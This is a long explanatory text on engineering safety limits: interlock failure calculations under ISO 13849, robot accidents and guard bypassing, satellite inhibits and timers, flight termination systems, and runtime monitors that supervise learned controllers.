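The level applies to the whole chain, and the failure rates of its parts add up. If the switch, the relay and the drive each fail dangerously 4 times per 100 million hours, each alone would qualify for level e, but the chain fails dangerously 12 times per 100 million hours and qualifies only for level d.

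Besides a low calculated rate, ISO 13849 has requirements for the circuit's structure, self-checks and software, and for its protection against failures that affect both channels. Lundteigen explains that designers can instead use IEC 62061, which has much the same scope but grades safety functions by "safety integrity level".

### Why two channels fail together

Suppose one channel of machine A's interlock fails dangerously, without anyone noticing, once per million hours. On its own, that channel would reach level c. The designers add a second, identical channel, so that either can stop the robot. A technician tests each channel separately once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Suppose also that 2 per cent of dangerous failures are common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables both channels at once.

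The shared failures are easy to calculate: 2 per cent of one per million hours is 2 per 100 million hours.

The remaining failures disable the interlock only if both channels fail separately between two tests. Each channel fails in this way 0.98 times per million hours. The chance that a channel has failed rises from zero right after a test to about 0.86 per cent by the end of the year, an average of 0.43 per cent. A given channel therefore fails when the other has already failed 0.98 × 0.43 per cent = 0.0042 times per million hours, or 0.42 times per 100 million. Either channel can fail first, so the total is double that, 0.84 times per 100 million hours.

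With λ for the failure rate of one channel, β for the shared fraction and T for the time between tests, the whole calculation is:

βλ + ((1 − β)λ)² × T = 2.0 + 0.84 = 2.84 failures per 100 million hours

The pair of channels fails about 35 times less often than a single channel and reaches performance level e. But 70 per cent of its remaining failures come from causes that affect both channels, which limits how much adding more channels can reduce the failure rate.

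| Arrangement | Dangerous failures per 100 million hours |
|---|---|
| One channel | 100 |
| Two channels, 2% shared, yearly test | 2.8 |
| The same, tested monthly | 2.1 |
| Three channels, 2% shared, yearly test | 2.0 |
| Two channels, 1% shared, yearly test | 1.9 |
| Two channels, 10% shared, yearly test | 10.7 |

Keeping the channels independent matters more than adding channels. Halving the fraction of failures the channels share helps slightly more than adding a third channel. Even ten channels would fail together twice per 100 million hours if the shared causes disabled all of them. If one failure in ten is shared, the pair of channels drops to level d.

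More frequent testing doesn't solve the problem either. A safety relay compares the two channels every time someone opens the gate, so it usually detects a single dead channel within a day. Separate failures therefore add very little risk, but when both channels fail in the same way, their signals still match and the relay detects no fault.

Shared causes are often mundane. Both wires may run through the same cable, or both switches may hang from the same loose bracket. A voltage surge can damage both inputs of a relay, and identical parts can have the same manufacturing defect. Designers can run the wires along different routes, use two kinds of switch and protect the inputs against surges. ISO 13849 awards points for such measures, and its simplified method assumes that shared causes account for 2 per cent of failures in designs that score at least 65 out of 100. That figure is a convention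 rather than a measurement taken on the gate in question.

In 2026, ISO published a technical report with a more flexible calculation method for one- and two-channel systems, which can handle, for example, channels with different failure rates. According to the summary of the ISO draft, the method assumes that failure rates are constant, and users must check whether this is true of their system. It often isn't true of parts that wear out, such as relay contacts, which become more likely to fail as they age.

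### What ISO 10218 changed in 2025

ISO 13849 sets out how to grade a safety function, and ISO 10218 specifies which functions an industrial robot needs. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 Part 1, which covers the robot itself, required only a few safety functions, while the 2025 edition requires more than 20, according to *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025). Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the committee's working group and works for the manufacturer Universal Robots, writes that every manufacturer has gaps to close. She expects the 2011 edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027.

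Much of the new text states explicitly what careful readers could already infer from the old edition. The explicit wording still helps the designers of machine B, whose protective distance is long enough only if the arm cannot exceed 1.5 metres per second. They need to know whether the robot's speed limit is a safety function with a stated performance level or only a setting in the ordinary controller.

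Nelson Shea mentions the harder case of a robot whose base moves. If the arm moves at 1.5 metres per second on a base that moves at 1 metre per second in the same direction, its hand approaches a person at 2.5 metres per second. Manufacturers now have to explain how to make the speed limit cover the combined movement.

The new edition also divides robots into two classes by their mass, maximum force and maximum speed. IDEC describes Class I robots as weaker, slower and less hazardous. Most industrial robots belong to Class II and have to meet stricter requirements. The class describes only the robot itself, and a weak arm holding a scalpel can still cause a serious injury. Part 2 of the standard therefore covers the complete installation, including the tool and the workpiece. A binding annex specifies how well the safety functions must perform.

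Both parts of ISO 10218 now include cybersecurity. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an overview by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), says that Part 1 covers cybersecurity only as far as it affects the robot's safety. The topic belongs in a safety standard because someone who changes a safety controller's settings over a network can disable both channels at once.

### Deaths at guarded robots

A working interlock may not protect someone who gets past it. In 1981, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese factory, went to repair a robot arm behind a safety fence. Unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, Urada climbed over it instead, accidentally activated the robot while it was in manual mode, and died when the arm crushed him. His colleagues did not know that opening the fence would turn off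 the robot.

In 1981, a robot in Japan crushed a mechanic named Urada against a processing machine. Four years later, the International Labour Organization cited the accident. It attributed most robot accidents to human error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. Urada did make a mistake, but the design made it easy to make. The fence was low enough to climb, and its interlock responded to an open fence, not to a person inside.

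In 1984, a worker in Michigan crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor and was fatally crushed by the back end of a robot, in an area he had apparently thought was safe. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) responded with *Request for Assistance in Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), which recommended barriers with interlocked gates and, as a backup, motion sensors, light curtains or floor sensors. A floor sensor would also have detected Urada. CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* on the Michigan death recommended fences instead of rails. It also warned that steel posts meant to restrict a runaway arm can create gaps where a person can get trapped.

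Ronald Adams, a 63-year-old machine repairman, died on 7 April 2025 at a Stellantis engine plant in Dundee, Michigan. The state's safety agency, MIOSHA, records that he was doing maintenance near a conveyor when a motorised arm pinned him to it. White (2025), on the World Socialist Web Site, describes the machine as an overhead gantry that lifts engine blocks.

Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, a Serbian report, relays further details from the Detroit News's account of the court documents. Adams was repairing a large washing machine for engine parts, which the arm loaded and unloaded. Two colleagues had gone on a break, and one returned a few minutes later to find him trapped.

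Adams's widow alleges in a lawsuit that the plant lacked adequate guards and safe working procedures. She also alleges that someone had "electronically bypassed" a safety mechanism on the washer with a special key, which ClubAlfa's *Corporate safety mantras fail* calls a "cheater key". This allegedly allowed Adams to work on the washer while the arm was not in a safe mode. The washer's supplier, Fives Cinetic, replied that the accident would not have happened if Stellantis had used safe working procedures. Adams's lawyer said there was no evidence that Adams himself had used the key. A judge refused to dismiss the case, but that does not prove the allegations.

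Another worker had reported two days earlier that the robot system moved while in test mode, according to the same documents. Whatever the court decides, the case raises the question of which machines an interlock should stop. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which does not apply in Michigan, requires safety-related controls to work coherently across a whole group of connected machines. Opening a washer's gate should therefore also stop the arm that loads the washer, if the arm can reach the person who opened the gate.

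These deaths seem to fit a common pattern. In South Korea, industrial robots killed 26 workers from 2014 to 2024, according to labour ministry statistics reported by the newspaper Segye Ilbo. In about 90 per cent of the fatal accidents, someone got caught, most often between the robot's arm and a nearby structure. About 60 per cent happened during repair, inspection, preparation and similar work, and in about 83 per cent of those cases the worker had not stopped the robot. So roughly half of all the fatal accidents happened during such work on a robot that could still move.

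The newspaper also reports 0.006 deaths a year per 1,000 robots in South Korea, compared with 0.004 in the United States, 0.003 in Japan and Britain, and 0.002 in Germany. These rates are too low to rank the countries firmly, especially Britain, which has few robots. Korean employers must install a fence at least 1.8 metres high around industrial robots, or sensors such as safety mats where a fence is impractical, but no outside body has to check compliance.

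### How often workers bypass guards

The best recent figures on bypassing come from Germany's statutory accident insurers. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, conducted between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2 per cent of the machines in their companies. On 17.2 per cent of machines the bypass was temporary, for a particular task, and on 10 per cent it was permanent. Permanent bypasses are especially dangerous because the next person to use the machine may not know about them.

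These are estimates from people who chose to answer, many of whom heard about the survey through safety fairs or social media, so the true share could be quite different. But KAN's *Machine safety* (2012), from a German commission on safety standards, reports that an earlier German study also found a high share, about 37 per cent of protective devices, on newer machines as well as old ones. The two figures do not show a decline, because the earlier study covered only metalworking and counted devices instead of machines. In the newer survey, the wood and metal industries had the highest estimate, 39.6 per cent of machines.

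With yearly tests, the two-channel interlock calculated above would be out of order without anyone noticing about 0.01 per cent of the time, which is about a thousandth of the survey's 10 per cent. The comparison is rough because the survey covers all kinds of safeguards. A factory that already has a level d interlock will probably gain more from finding out why workers bypass it than from upgrading it to level e.

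Workers defeat interlocked gates and other movable guards more often than other safeguards. In the survey, 45.4 per cent of respondents said this happened frequently or permanently, compared with 32.1 per cent for fixed guards and 14.9 per cent for devices such as light barriers. DGUV explains that people find these devices less of a hindrance.

The most common occasions were finding and clearing faults, which 63.3 per cent named, followed by setting up the machine (52.1 per cent) and repairing it (51.1 per cent). In all these tasks, a worker may need to see the machine move. If machine A's welds are a few millimetres off, a technician may have to stand close to the arm to watch where the electrodes touch the metal. If the robot offers no safe way to do this with the gate open, the technician can either guess at the correction or defeat the switch.

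Just over half of the respondents said that a superior had known of at least one case of bypassing. Where managers tolerated bypassing, respondents reported defeated safeguards on 33 per cent of machines, compared with 22.9 per cent elsewhere, and were about twice as likely to report that it had caused an accident (36.8 against 17.9 per cent). Some of this difference may arise because people who know their company well have heard about both the accidents and the managers' attitude. Tolerance still seems likely to play a part, because a worker who expects trouble for taping over a switch has a reason not to do it.

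Machine makers sometimes set a bad example. About one respondent in five had seen a manufacturer's employees defeat safeguards while installing or servicing a machine. Some reported that new machines arrived with substitute actuators, which make an open gate register as closed.

### Giving workers a safe way to do the job

The most reliable remedy is to remove the reason for going through the gate. Suppose the part feeder inside machine A's fence jams ten times a shift, and stopping the robot, clearing the jam and restarting takes three minutes each time. With a bypass, a worker could clear each jam in thirty seconds and save 25 minutes a shift. If engineers improve the feeder so that it jams only once a shift, the factory saves 27 minutes, and a bypass would save only another two and a half minutes. The European Union's regulation requires manufacturers to limit the need for operators to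 intervene and, where technically possible, to put adjustment and maintenance points outside the danger zone. For a welding robot, this could mean a device that changes worn electrode tips automatically.

For repairs that don't require movement, workers should cut off the energy and lock the isolating switch. The regulation requires such switches to be lockable if reconnecting the energy could endanger someone. Each worker can then attach a personal padlock, so that nobody can restart the machine until the last person has come out. An interlock is a poor substitute, because a colleague can accidentally defeat it by closing the gate and pressing the restart button.

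Some tasks do require the robot to move while a person is close to it. For these, the regulation allows a machine to run with a guard open or a protective device disabled, but only in a special mode. The switch that selects this mode must meet four conditions at the same time:

1. It disables all other modes, so the welding program cannot start while the technician is inside.
2. Hazardous movements happen only while someone keeps operating a control. This is called hold-to-run.
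3. The machine runs only under conditions of reduced risk, such as low speed, and linked sequences cannot create a hazard. For example, the robot must not set off a conveyor beside the technician.
4. Nobody can start a hazardous movement by acting on the machine's sensors, whether on purpose or by accident.

If a machine cannot meet all four conditions, the selector must activate other measures that make the area safe for the person working there. In either case, the operator must be able to control the parts from the place where they are adjusted.

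Robots commonly use a three-position switch on the hand-held control panel for hold-to-run control. The arm can move only while the technician holds the switch in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops it, because a frightened person may do either. The usual speed limit in this mode is 0.25 metres per second. If the technician takes half a second to react, the arm travels about 12 centimetres at that speed before the stop begins, compared with 75 centimetres at 1.5 metres per second.

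The fourth condition is easy to overlook. Many machines start their next step when a sensor detects a part, but a hand or sleeve can trigger the same sensor. Segye Ilbo reports that in 2023 a robot at a South Korean produce-sorting centre misidentified a worker as a box and killed him with its gripper.

The condition matters more for machine B, because its cameras are sensors and its learned model may respond to anything they show. A technician's hand in front of the lens could start a movement. So while the guard is open, the model should have no path to the motors, and the arm should accept only simple movement commands from the hand-held panel.

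Both the regulation and ISO 10218-1 call for a mode selector that people can lock in each position, for example with a removable key, or an alternative that restricts certain functions to certain people, such as access codes. The mode key and a cheater key both let a worker near a live machine with the gate open, but only the mode key also imposes low speed and hold-to-run control. Workers will still be tempted to use the cheater key if the official mode is too slow or awkward for the job, so designers should try out the mode with the technicians who will use it.

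In the survey, 72.4 per cent of respondents said that intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that distinguish people from machinery and controls that detect bypassing, would help most. A simple way to detect a bypass is to have the safety controller prevent the robot from starting the first shift of the day until someone has opened and closed each gate and both channels have changed state. A substitute actuator taped to the switch would keep the channels on, so the robot would not start.

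## Building fixed limits into a satellite

A technician can walk up to a stopped robot arm, release its brakes and replace a worn switch, but nobody can do that for a satellite in orbit. Starfish Space lost contact with Otter 24C, a craft built to service other satellites, and concluded with NASA and the company Astro Digital that it could not be recovered, as Wall reports in *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft* (2026).

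Operators often cannot contact even a working satellite. In low orbit, it passes over a given ground station for about ten minutes at a time. A satellite also endangers different people than a factory robot does: technicians who work beside it before launch, and people on the ground during launch and re-entry. In orbit, a faulty satellite can collide with other craft or jam their radio signals, and its owners may lose the mission.

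JPL's practice, as NASA describes it, is to put a protective response on board only if ground controllers could not practically carry it out, or if it has to happen within two weeks of the fault. A thruster stuck open qualifies because it can empty a tank in minutes.

### Three breaks between the tank and the thruster

Suppose machine C, the satellite that follows stored commands, carries hydrazine, a toxic propellant that turns into hot gas inside its thrusters. If a thruster fires while technicians work beside the craft, it could kill them. Engineers prevent this with inhibits, which are physical breaks between an energy source and a hazardous function.

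On machine C, the propellant has to pass through three valves in a row. The first, near the tank, stays in its last position without power. The other two sit in the thruster, and springs close them when the current stops. Each valve has its own electrical switch. A firing then takes four steps:

1. The satellite leaves the rocket, which releases spring-loaded separation switches and connects the battery to the thruster circuits.
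2. A relay sends a pulse of current to the tank valve, which opens.
3. A second relay opens the first thruster valve.
4. A transistor opens the last valve for 0.2 seconds, and the thruster fires.

If any of the three valves stays shut, no propellant gets through.

NASA's safety rules for payloads call a hazard catastrophic if it could, for example, kill someone or destroy the launch vehicle. No combination of two failures or operator errors may lead to such a hazard, so a function that could cause one needs three independent inhibits. For less severe hazards, the craft has to withstand only one failure, so two inhibits are enough. JPL's fault protection, which mainly exists to save the mission, also assumes as a minimum that only one fault occurs at a time.

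For payloads on the Space Shuttle, NASA also required crews or controllers to be able to monitor at least two of the three inhibits. A relay that has welded shut looks normal from outside, but it leaves the craft with only two working inhibits.

The three inhibits also have to be independent, because a shared cause can disable all of them at once, just as it can disable both channels of a gate interlock.

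In March 1999 a single fault overrode both safeguards on the cover of NASA's infrared telescope WIRE, ending its mission during its first orbit. According to *Lessons from Mistakes*, a 2007 article from the Aerospace Corporation, a US space research centre, two inhibits, "arm" and "fire", protected the small explosive charges that would open the cover, but the same chip commanded both. When the chip received power, it unexpectedly switched on all its outputs, so the cover opened early and the telescope lost all the frozen coolant it needed. The article calls commanding both inhibits from one chip a common design oversight.

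Some rockets have had too few inhibits. In 2003 a static discharge set off an igniter on a Brazilian rocket that workers were preparing for launch. According to the Aerospace Corporation, the accident killed 21 people, and the rocket had no safe-arm devices, which can contain an accidental ignition.

### What a computer may control

An inhibit must physically interrupt something, so a line of code that blocks a thruster command does not qualify. A computer may operate relays that serve as inhibits, but NASA distinguishes an inhibit from its controls and counts only the inhibit towards the three. If one computer controls all three relays, a single software error can close them all, as WIRE's chip did.

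NASA's Shuttle rules required designers to assume that a computer in charge of a hazardous system could fail completely after a single fault. Of the three required means of preventing a catastrophe, at least one had to be independent of the computer. Computers could provide both of the others only if the designers used separate computers running separately written programs.

Separation switches are a simple way to keep one break in the circuit outside the computer's control. No command can close them while the satellite is attached to the rocket. Similarly, technicians can leave out a connector until shortly before launch.

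Once machine D, the satellite steered by a neural network, is in orbit and a safe distance from other craft, most of these inhibits are no longer needed. The satellite's operators have to open the tank valve so that the network can use the thrusters. Inhibits can prevent an unauthorised firing, but once they are removed, a timer is needed to limit how long a thruster fires.

### Watchdog and cut-off timers

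A watchdog timer is a counter in a circuit separate from the processor. A working program resets it regularly, for example every half second. If the program freezes and stops resetting the counter, it reaches zero after perhaps two seconds and the circuit restarts the computer.

The watchdog detects only that the resets have stopped. If a program gets stuck in a loop that includes the reset instruction, the timer never runs out. Designers can reduce this risk by letting the program reset the timer only after each of its main tasks has finished a cycle.

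A satellite with a nearly empty battery can also get stuck restarting. The computer starts, draws current and pulls the voltage down until it shuts off. The voltage then recovers slightly and the computer starts again. The Aerospace Corporation advises reviewers to check that a craft can restart without entering this cycle. One remedy is an under-voltage lockout, which McDonald and Lightsey recommend in *Fault Management in Small Satellites*. If the lockout disconnects equipment at 6.4 volts and reconnects it only at 7.2, the solar panels have time to charge the battery.

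For thrusters, a cut-off timer gives more direct protection than a watchdog. It starts when current reaches the valve and removes the current after a fixed time. The program cannot reset it during the firing. If machine D's small thrusters normally fire for up to half a second, a one-second cut-off leaves room for normal use and quickly ends a stuck firing. The main engine may have to burn for ten minutes, so it needs its own timer. If the small thrusters shared that ten-minute limit, a stuck one could fire for about 1,200 times its normal maximum.

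### Clementine

Clementine, a small US Defense Department and NASA spacecraft, mapped the Moon in early 1994 and then set off for an asteroid. On 7 May, according to NASA, a computer problem caused a thruster to fire until the propellant was gone, leaving the craft tumbling out of control. *Crash and Burn* (Ganssle, 2000) reports that the valves of four of its 12 attitude thrusters had opened.

Accounts differ on whether Clementine had a watchdog. The Aerospace Corporation describes a "watchdog" algorithm that was meant to stop excessive firing but could not run, because the computer had frozen just after commanding a thruster to fire. NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997) describes an accident on an unnamed spacecraft for which an independent watchdog timer was planned but never built, for lack of resources. Both accounts mention software fixes that engineers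 had prepared but not uploaded, including, in NASA's, a correction for a faulty countdown timer.

The two accounts therefore probably describe the same accident but refer to different timers. Clementine's software time limit ran on the same computer whose fault it was supposed to contain, so it stopped working when the computer did. The spacecraft had no separate timer that could have closed the valves.

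Sources also disagree about how much propellant Clementine lost. According to NASA's page, it lost all of it, while a 1997 National Academies report mentions only the attitude control gas. Sorensen and Spudis's *The Clementine mission* lists one propellant system for large course changes and a smaller one for tasks such as changing the craft's spin. The smaller system probably ran dry, which was enough to end the mission because a craft that cannot control its orientation cannot aim its main engine.

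### NEAR

The engineers of NEAR, a NASA spacecraft bound for the asteroid Eros, learned from Clementine and wired their thruster watchdog into the hardware. When NEAR had similar trouble in December 1998, its thrusters fired thousands of times, and the watchdog instantly cut off each firing, according to the Aerospace Corporation, which credits the watchdog with saving the craft.

The rescue looks less complete in Ganssle's summary of the investigation. The thrusters fired for a total of about 7,900 seconds over many hours and used 29 kilograms of propellant. NEAR lost its entire reserve and reached Eros 13 months late. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 firings, the average firing lasted four seconds or less, so a limit on single firings could not have prevented the loss.

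A second limit, on total firing time, would have helped. NEAR used about 3.7 grams of propellant per second of firing, so a cut-off after ten minutes would have capped the loss at 2.2 kilograms. But some of those firings may have helped to turn the craft back towards the Sun, and without them its battery might have run flat. When machine D reaches its total limit, the neural network should therefore lose control of the thrusters, with a small reserve left for the rule-based controller.

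NEAR's trouble began when a software limit needlessly ended a planned 15-minute burn. The craft had exceeded the limit by shaking sideways for less than a second as the main engine started. The shaking was normal for a craft of that shape, but the engineers had not expected it. The software then ran a recovery script that lacked some of the necessary commands.

### When the ground falls silent

A command-loss timer measures the time since the satellite last received a valid command. When the timer reaches its limit, the satellite starts its routine for restoring the radio link.

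In April 1978 NASA's ground team inadvertently sent Voyager 2 no commands for a week. The timer ran out and the craft switched to its backup receiver, which had a fault that kept it from following changes in the signal's frequency. When the craft later switched back, the main receiver worked for about half an hour and then failed permanently. The controllers had to wait another week for the timer to select the backup again. They then reached it by carefully adjusting the frequency they sent, and Voyager 2 depended on the backup receiver for decades.

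The timer had turned a forgotten command into an emergency, but it was also the only way out once the main receiver had failed.

Such a timer needs testing with equipment that has already failed. NASA's *MPL Uplink Loss Timer Software/Test Errors* (2001) recommends testing the switch to backup equipment for every phase of the mission, with a failure in either the main or the backup set. The lesson came from Mars Polar Lander, whose team had not fully verified the switch before launch.

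On machine D, the neural network must not be able to reset the command-loss timer. Otherwise the network could keep steering indefinitely after contact was lost. Only a command from the ground should reset the timer, so the receiver needs a way to authenticate commands.

### The duty to stop transmitting

Satellites share a limited range of radio frequencies, so one that transmits when it shouldn't can disrupt the services of others. Under provision 22.1 of the Radio Regulations of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, satellites must carry devices that ensure their transmissions stop immediately on a radio command whenever the regulations require it.

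The long-standing US counterpart, section 25.207 of the Federal Communications Commission's rules, also accepts other ways of ensuring that transmissions end, such as a timer or a battery with a limited life.

Galaxy 15 was a television satellite that Intelsat operated above a fixed point on the equator. On 5 April 2010 it stopped responding to commands, but its transmitters stayed on. Intelsat sent it many thousands of commands without success. Meanwhile, the satellite drifted east, where it could pick up signals meant for neighbouring satellites and send them back to Earth.

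From about 23 May, Galaxy 15 passed close to AMC-11, which belonged to another operator, SES, and used the same frequencies. The two companies avoided serious disruption by moving AMC-11 and sending its signals through a larger antenna. In December Galaxy 15 lost its orientation, its battery ran down and its electronics restarted. It accepted commands again on 23 December, after 262 days.

Galaxy 15 could stop transmitting on command, as provision 22.1 requires, but this ability depended on the electronics that had failed. A separate timer would have stopped the transmissions without a command, and it would have had 48 days to do so before the satellite approached AMC-11.

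Galaxy 15 recovered by accident when its battery went flat, and a power interruption may also have revived IMAGE, a NASA science satellite that stopped transmitting in December 2005. According to the Aerospace Corporation, radiation had tripped the circuit breaker protecting the satellite's only radio unit, but a design flaw made the breaker's status still read as on, so the fault-protection software never reset it. An amateur astronomer picked up the satellite's signal in January 2018. Designers can build in this kind of reset by having the command-loss timer switch the radio equipment off and on again.

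### Setting the timer

Suppose machine C's operators contact it every 12 hours, and its transmitter turns off after seven days without a command. Seven days is 14 intervals of 12 hours, so the operators can miss 13 contacts in a row and still reset the timer at the fourteenth, as long as the designers set the timer a few minutes longer than seven days to give that command time to arrive.

| Cut-off | Missed contacts it tolerates | Effect of a four-day breakdown on the ground | Longest unwanted transmission after the link fails |
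|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | A healthy satellite goes silent | 1 day |
| 2 days | 3 | A healthy satellite goes silent | 2 days |
| 7 days | 13 | None | 7 days |
| 30 days | 59 | None | 30 days |

If 5 per cent of contacts fail at random, a one-day cut-off would silence a healthy satellite nearly twice a year, because two failures in a row are enough to trigger it. A two-day cut-off needs four failures in a row, which would happen about once in 220 years, so two days looks ample on these figures.

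But missed contacts often have a shared cause. A flood at the control centre or a broken antenna can block every contact for days. The setting therefore depends mainly on how long the ground team would need to restore contact after its worst plausible breakdown. If that is four days, a setting of seven days leaves a reasonable margin. A second ground station far from the first would allow a shorter setting.

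A longer setting leaves other radio users exposed to interference for longer. Even 30 days would have been short enough for Galaxy 15, which took seven weeks to drift near its neighbour. But a transmitter that strays onto the wrong frequency can cause interference within minutes, and with a 30-day setting other users would have to put up with it for most of a month.

The response can also come in stages. Machine C could try its spare receiver after two days and turn off its transmitter after seven. It should never turn off its receivers permanently, so that a single command can restore the service after a false alarm. With contacts every 12 hours, it would usually lose half a day of transmissions once the ground station is working again.

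### Rockets that end their own flight

Many rockets now carry an autonomous flight termination system, a clear example of a fixed limit that acts without a person. It stops the rocket if it goes off course. Before that, for decades, safety officers on the ground tracked each launch and could send a command to destroy the rocket. SpaceX first relied on an autonomous system for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017.

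The system has processors and position sensors separate from those that steer the rocket. It continuously calculates where the wreckage would land if the engines stopped at that moment. Before launch, safety engineers load boundaries that this impact point must not cross, along with other rules, such as how long the system may go without valid position data. If the rocket breaks a rule, the system shuts down the engines or fires charges that rip open the tanks. The guidance computer cannot change the rules or block the response.

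Speed is one reason to put the decision on board. Suppose the impact point is moving towards a coast at 5 kilometres per second. It would move 15 kilometres if a person took three seconds to notice the problem and send a command, but only one kilometre if a computer reacted in 0.2 seconds. With an onboard computer, engineers can therefore draw the boundary closer to the coast and stop fewer rockets that might have recovered.

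An on-board system also doesn't depend on a radio link to the ground. In May 2017, safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron even though the rocket was on course, because misconfigured ground equipment had lost the rocket's position data.

A correct decision to end a flight may not destroy the rocket immediately. On the first full flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the termination system fired its charges, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. At the speed in the example, an impact point would move 200 kilometres in that time, although it would move far less once the engines had lost thrust.

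A fixed rule suits flight termination unusually well because the possible harm is severe, a computer can react faster than any person, and position is easy to measure. When an uncrewed rocket launches over empty sea, a false alarm destroys the rocket and its cargo but is unlikely to hurt anyone. Destroying the craft would be a poor choice for machines C and D, because fragments in orbit can endanger other craft for years.

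### A satellite that receives no commands

AstroForge, a Californian company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to launch a satellite called Autonomy-1 into Earth orbit in early 2027. Its chief executive, Matt Gialich, announced the mission on 22 September 2026. Wall's *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (2026) quotes him as writing that after separation from the rocket "we do not intend to send the spacecraft a single command". Data will flow only from the satellite to the ground.

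Solo, which the company calls an intelligence model, will make the satellite's decisions. It runs on top of conventional, deterministic flight software. On an earlier mission, Solo is to make decisions that the spacecraft does not carry out.

Autonomy-1's operators do not intend to send it commands, but they could still intervene in an emergency if it has a working receiver. It is unclear from the quoted passages whether it will have one. Without one, every limit has to work on board from the moment of separation.

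An ordinary command-loss timer would be useless, since it would run out on every mission that went to plan. The designers could instead use a timer that turns off the transmitter on a fixed date. That might satisfy the US rule as worded, but it is hard to reconcile with provision 22.1 of the Radio Regulations, which calls for an immediate stop by radio command. If the satellite began to interfere with other users on the first day of a 90-day mission, the interference could last almost three months.

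Safe mode would also have to work differently, because no instructions would come from the ground. The conventional software would have to decide when to resume work. It should limit how many times it tries, so that the same fault cannot keep sending the craft back into safe mode.

If the satellite has thrusters, it needs hardware limits on the length of each firing and on total firing time, because its operators could not stop a bad manoeuvre. They also could not pass on a warning about approaching debris. Leaving out the thrusters would reduce the danger to others, as would a low orbit, where the thin upper atmosphere soon drags a dead satellite down. At the end of the mission, a timer would have to disconnect the solar panels so that the battery runs down and is less likely to burst and scatter debris.

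Unlike those on other spacecraft, these limits could not be corrected after launch, because the satellite would have no receiver. NEAR's engineers misjudged how much their craft would shake, but they could repair the software afterwards. Without a receiver, a threshold that is too strict would keep interrupting the satellite's work until the mission ended.

A small receiver that can only turn off the transmitter and close the thruster valves would remove the most serious of these problems. It would work like the emergency stop on a factory robot, and AstroForge could not use it to send Solo any other commands. If the receiver went unused, AstroForge could still complete a mission without sending a single command.

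## Supervising a learned controller while it runs

In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the learned controller's actions during operation and corrects or replaces those that would break a constraint. It can therefore steer a satellite whose neural network has gone wrong, whereas a cut-off timer can only close machine D's thruster valve and a relay can only cut the power to machine B's motors.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) explains why a run-time monitor suits controllers that nobody can fully verify. The monitor works from the machine's state and the proposed command, so it works the same way whether the command comes from a formula, a neural network or a person. As with a separate safety relay, engineers can verify the monitor once and keep it when the learned model changes, as long as the machine stays the same.

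### The Simplex design

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, credit to the computer scientist Lui Sha, one of the paper's authors. It has three parts:

- A high-performance controller does the normal work. Nobody has shown that it is safe.
- A backup controller can do much less but is simple enough for engineers to verify.
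- A monitor determines which of the two drives the actuators.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers first used the Simplex architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update controllers while they ran. On machine D, the neural network is the high-performance controller and the rule-based controller is the backup.

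A supervised controller can also be a human pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Then Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system introduced on the jets less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

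### Switching while the backup can still recover

A monitor that waits until the machine breaks a limit will usually act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not broken the limit because it has not hit the wall, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. If the car can slow by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 125 metres to stop from that speed, so the monitor has to apply the brakes at least that far away. In general, a machine that can brake at a rate *a* can stop within a distance *d* only if its speed is at most √(2ad).

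The takeover point depends on how hard the backup can brake. With the figures used earlier, machine D's backup has to take over at 48.5 degrees from the Sun to keep the camera out of the 45-degree zone. If a worn wheel halves the braking, stopping takes 20 seconds instead of 10, and the takeover point moves out to 51 degrees. The network might be able to stop faster, for example by also using the thrusters, but the monitor cannot rely on that.

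For a simple machine, engineers can calculate all the recoverable states beforehand and store them. For a complicated one, this calculation may be impossible or may leave out many states that are in fact recoverable. The alternative is to simulate the backup during operation. In each control cycle, the monitor goes through four steps:

1. It takes the network's latest command and predicts the machine's state one step later.
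2. From that state, it simulates the backup bringing the machine to a condition it can hold, such as pointing its panels at the Sun.
3. If the simulated path stays within every limit, the command goes to the actuators.
4. Otherwise, the monitor discards the command and runs the backup from the present state.

The last step is safe because the present state passed the same test one cycle earlier. If the machine starts in a recoverable state and the predictions are correct, it stays recoverable whatever the network does.

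The simulated path has to end in a state the machine can hold, because otherwise the danger might begin just after the simulation stops. A car's path can end with the car standing still, while an aeroplane's might end in a circle at a safe height. Auto GCAS simulates one manoeuvre, a roll to level wings followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, and starts the manoeuvre when the predicted path comes too close to the terrain.

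This kind of monitor can even use an unverified backup. If the backup fails to find a safe path in one cycle, the machine follows the last path that passed the test.

### Filters that change a command as little as possible

Switching is abrupt, so machine D follows the network completely at 48.6 degrees and not at all at 48.4. A safety filter instead replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one.

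Suppose machine B's model commands the arm to move at 0.8 metres per second towards a wall and 0.6 along it. The limit at that distance is 0.5 towards the wall. A Simplex monitor would discard the whole command and run the backup. A filter would reduce the speed towards the wall to 0.5 and leave the speed along it at 0.6. If the model had commanded only 0.3 towards the wall, the filter would have changed nothing. The software that cut back commands in the robot experiment by Leet and colleagues was a very simple filter.

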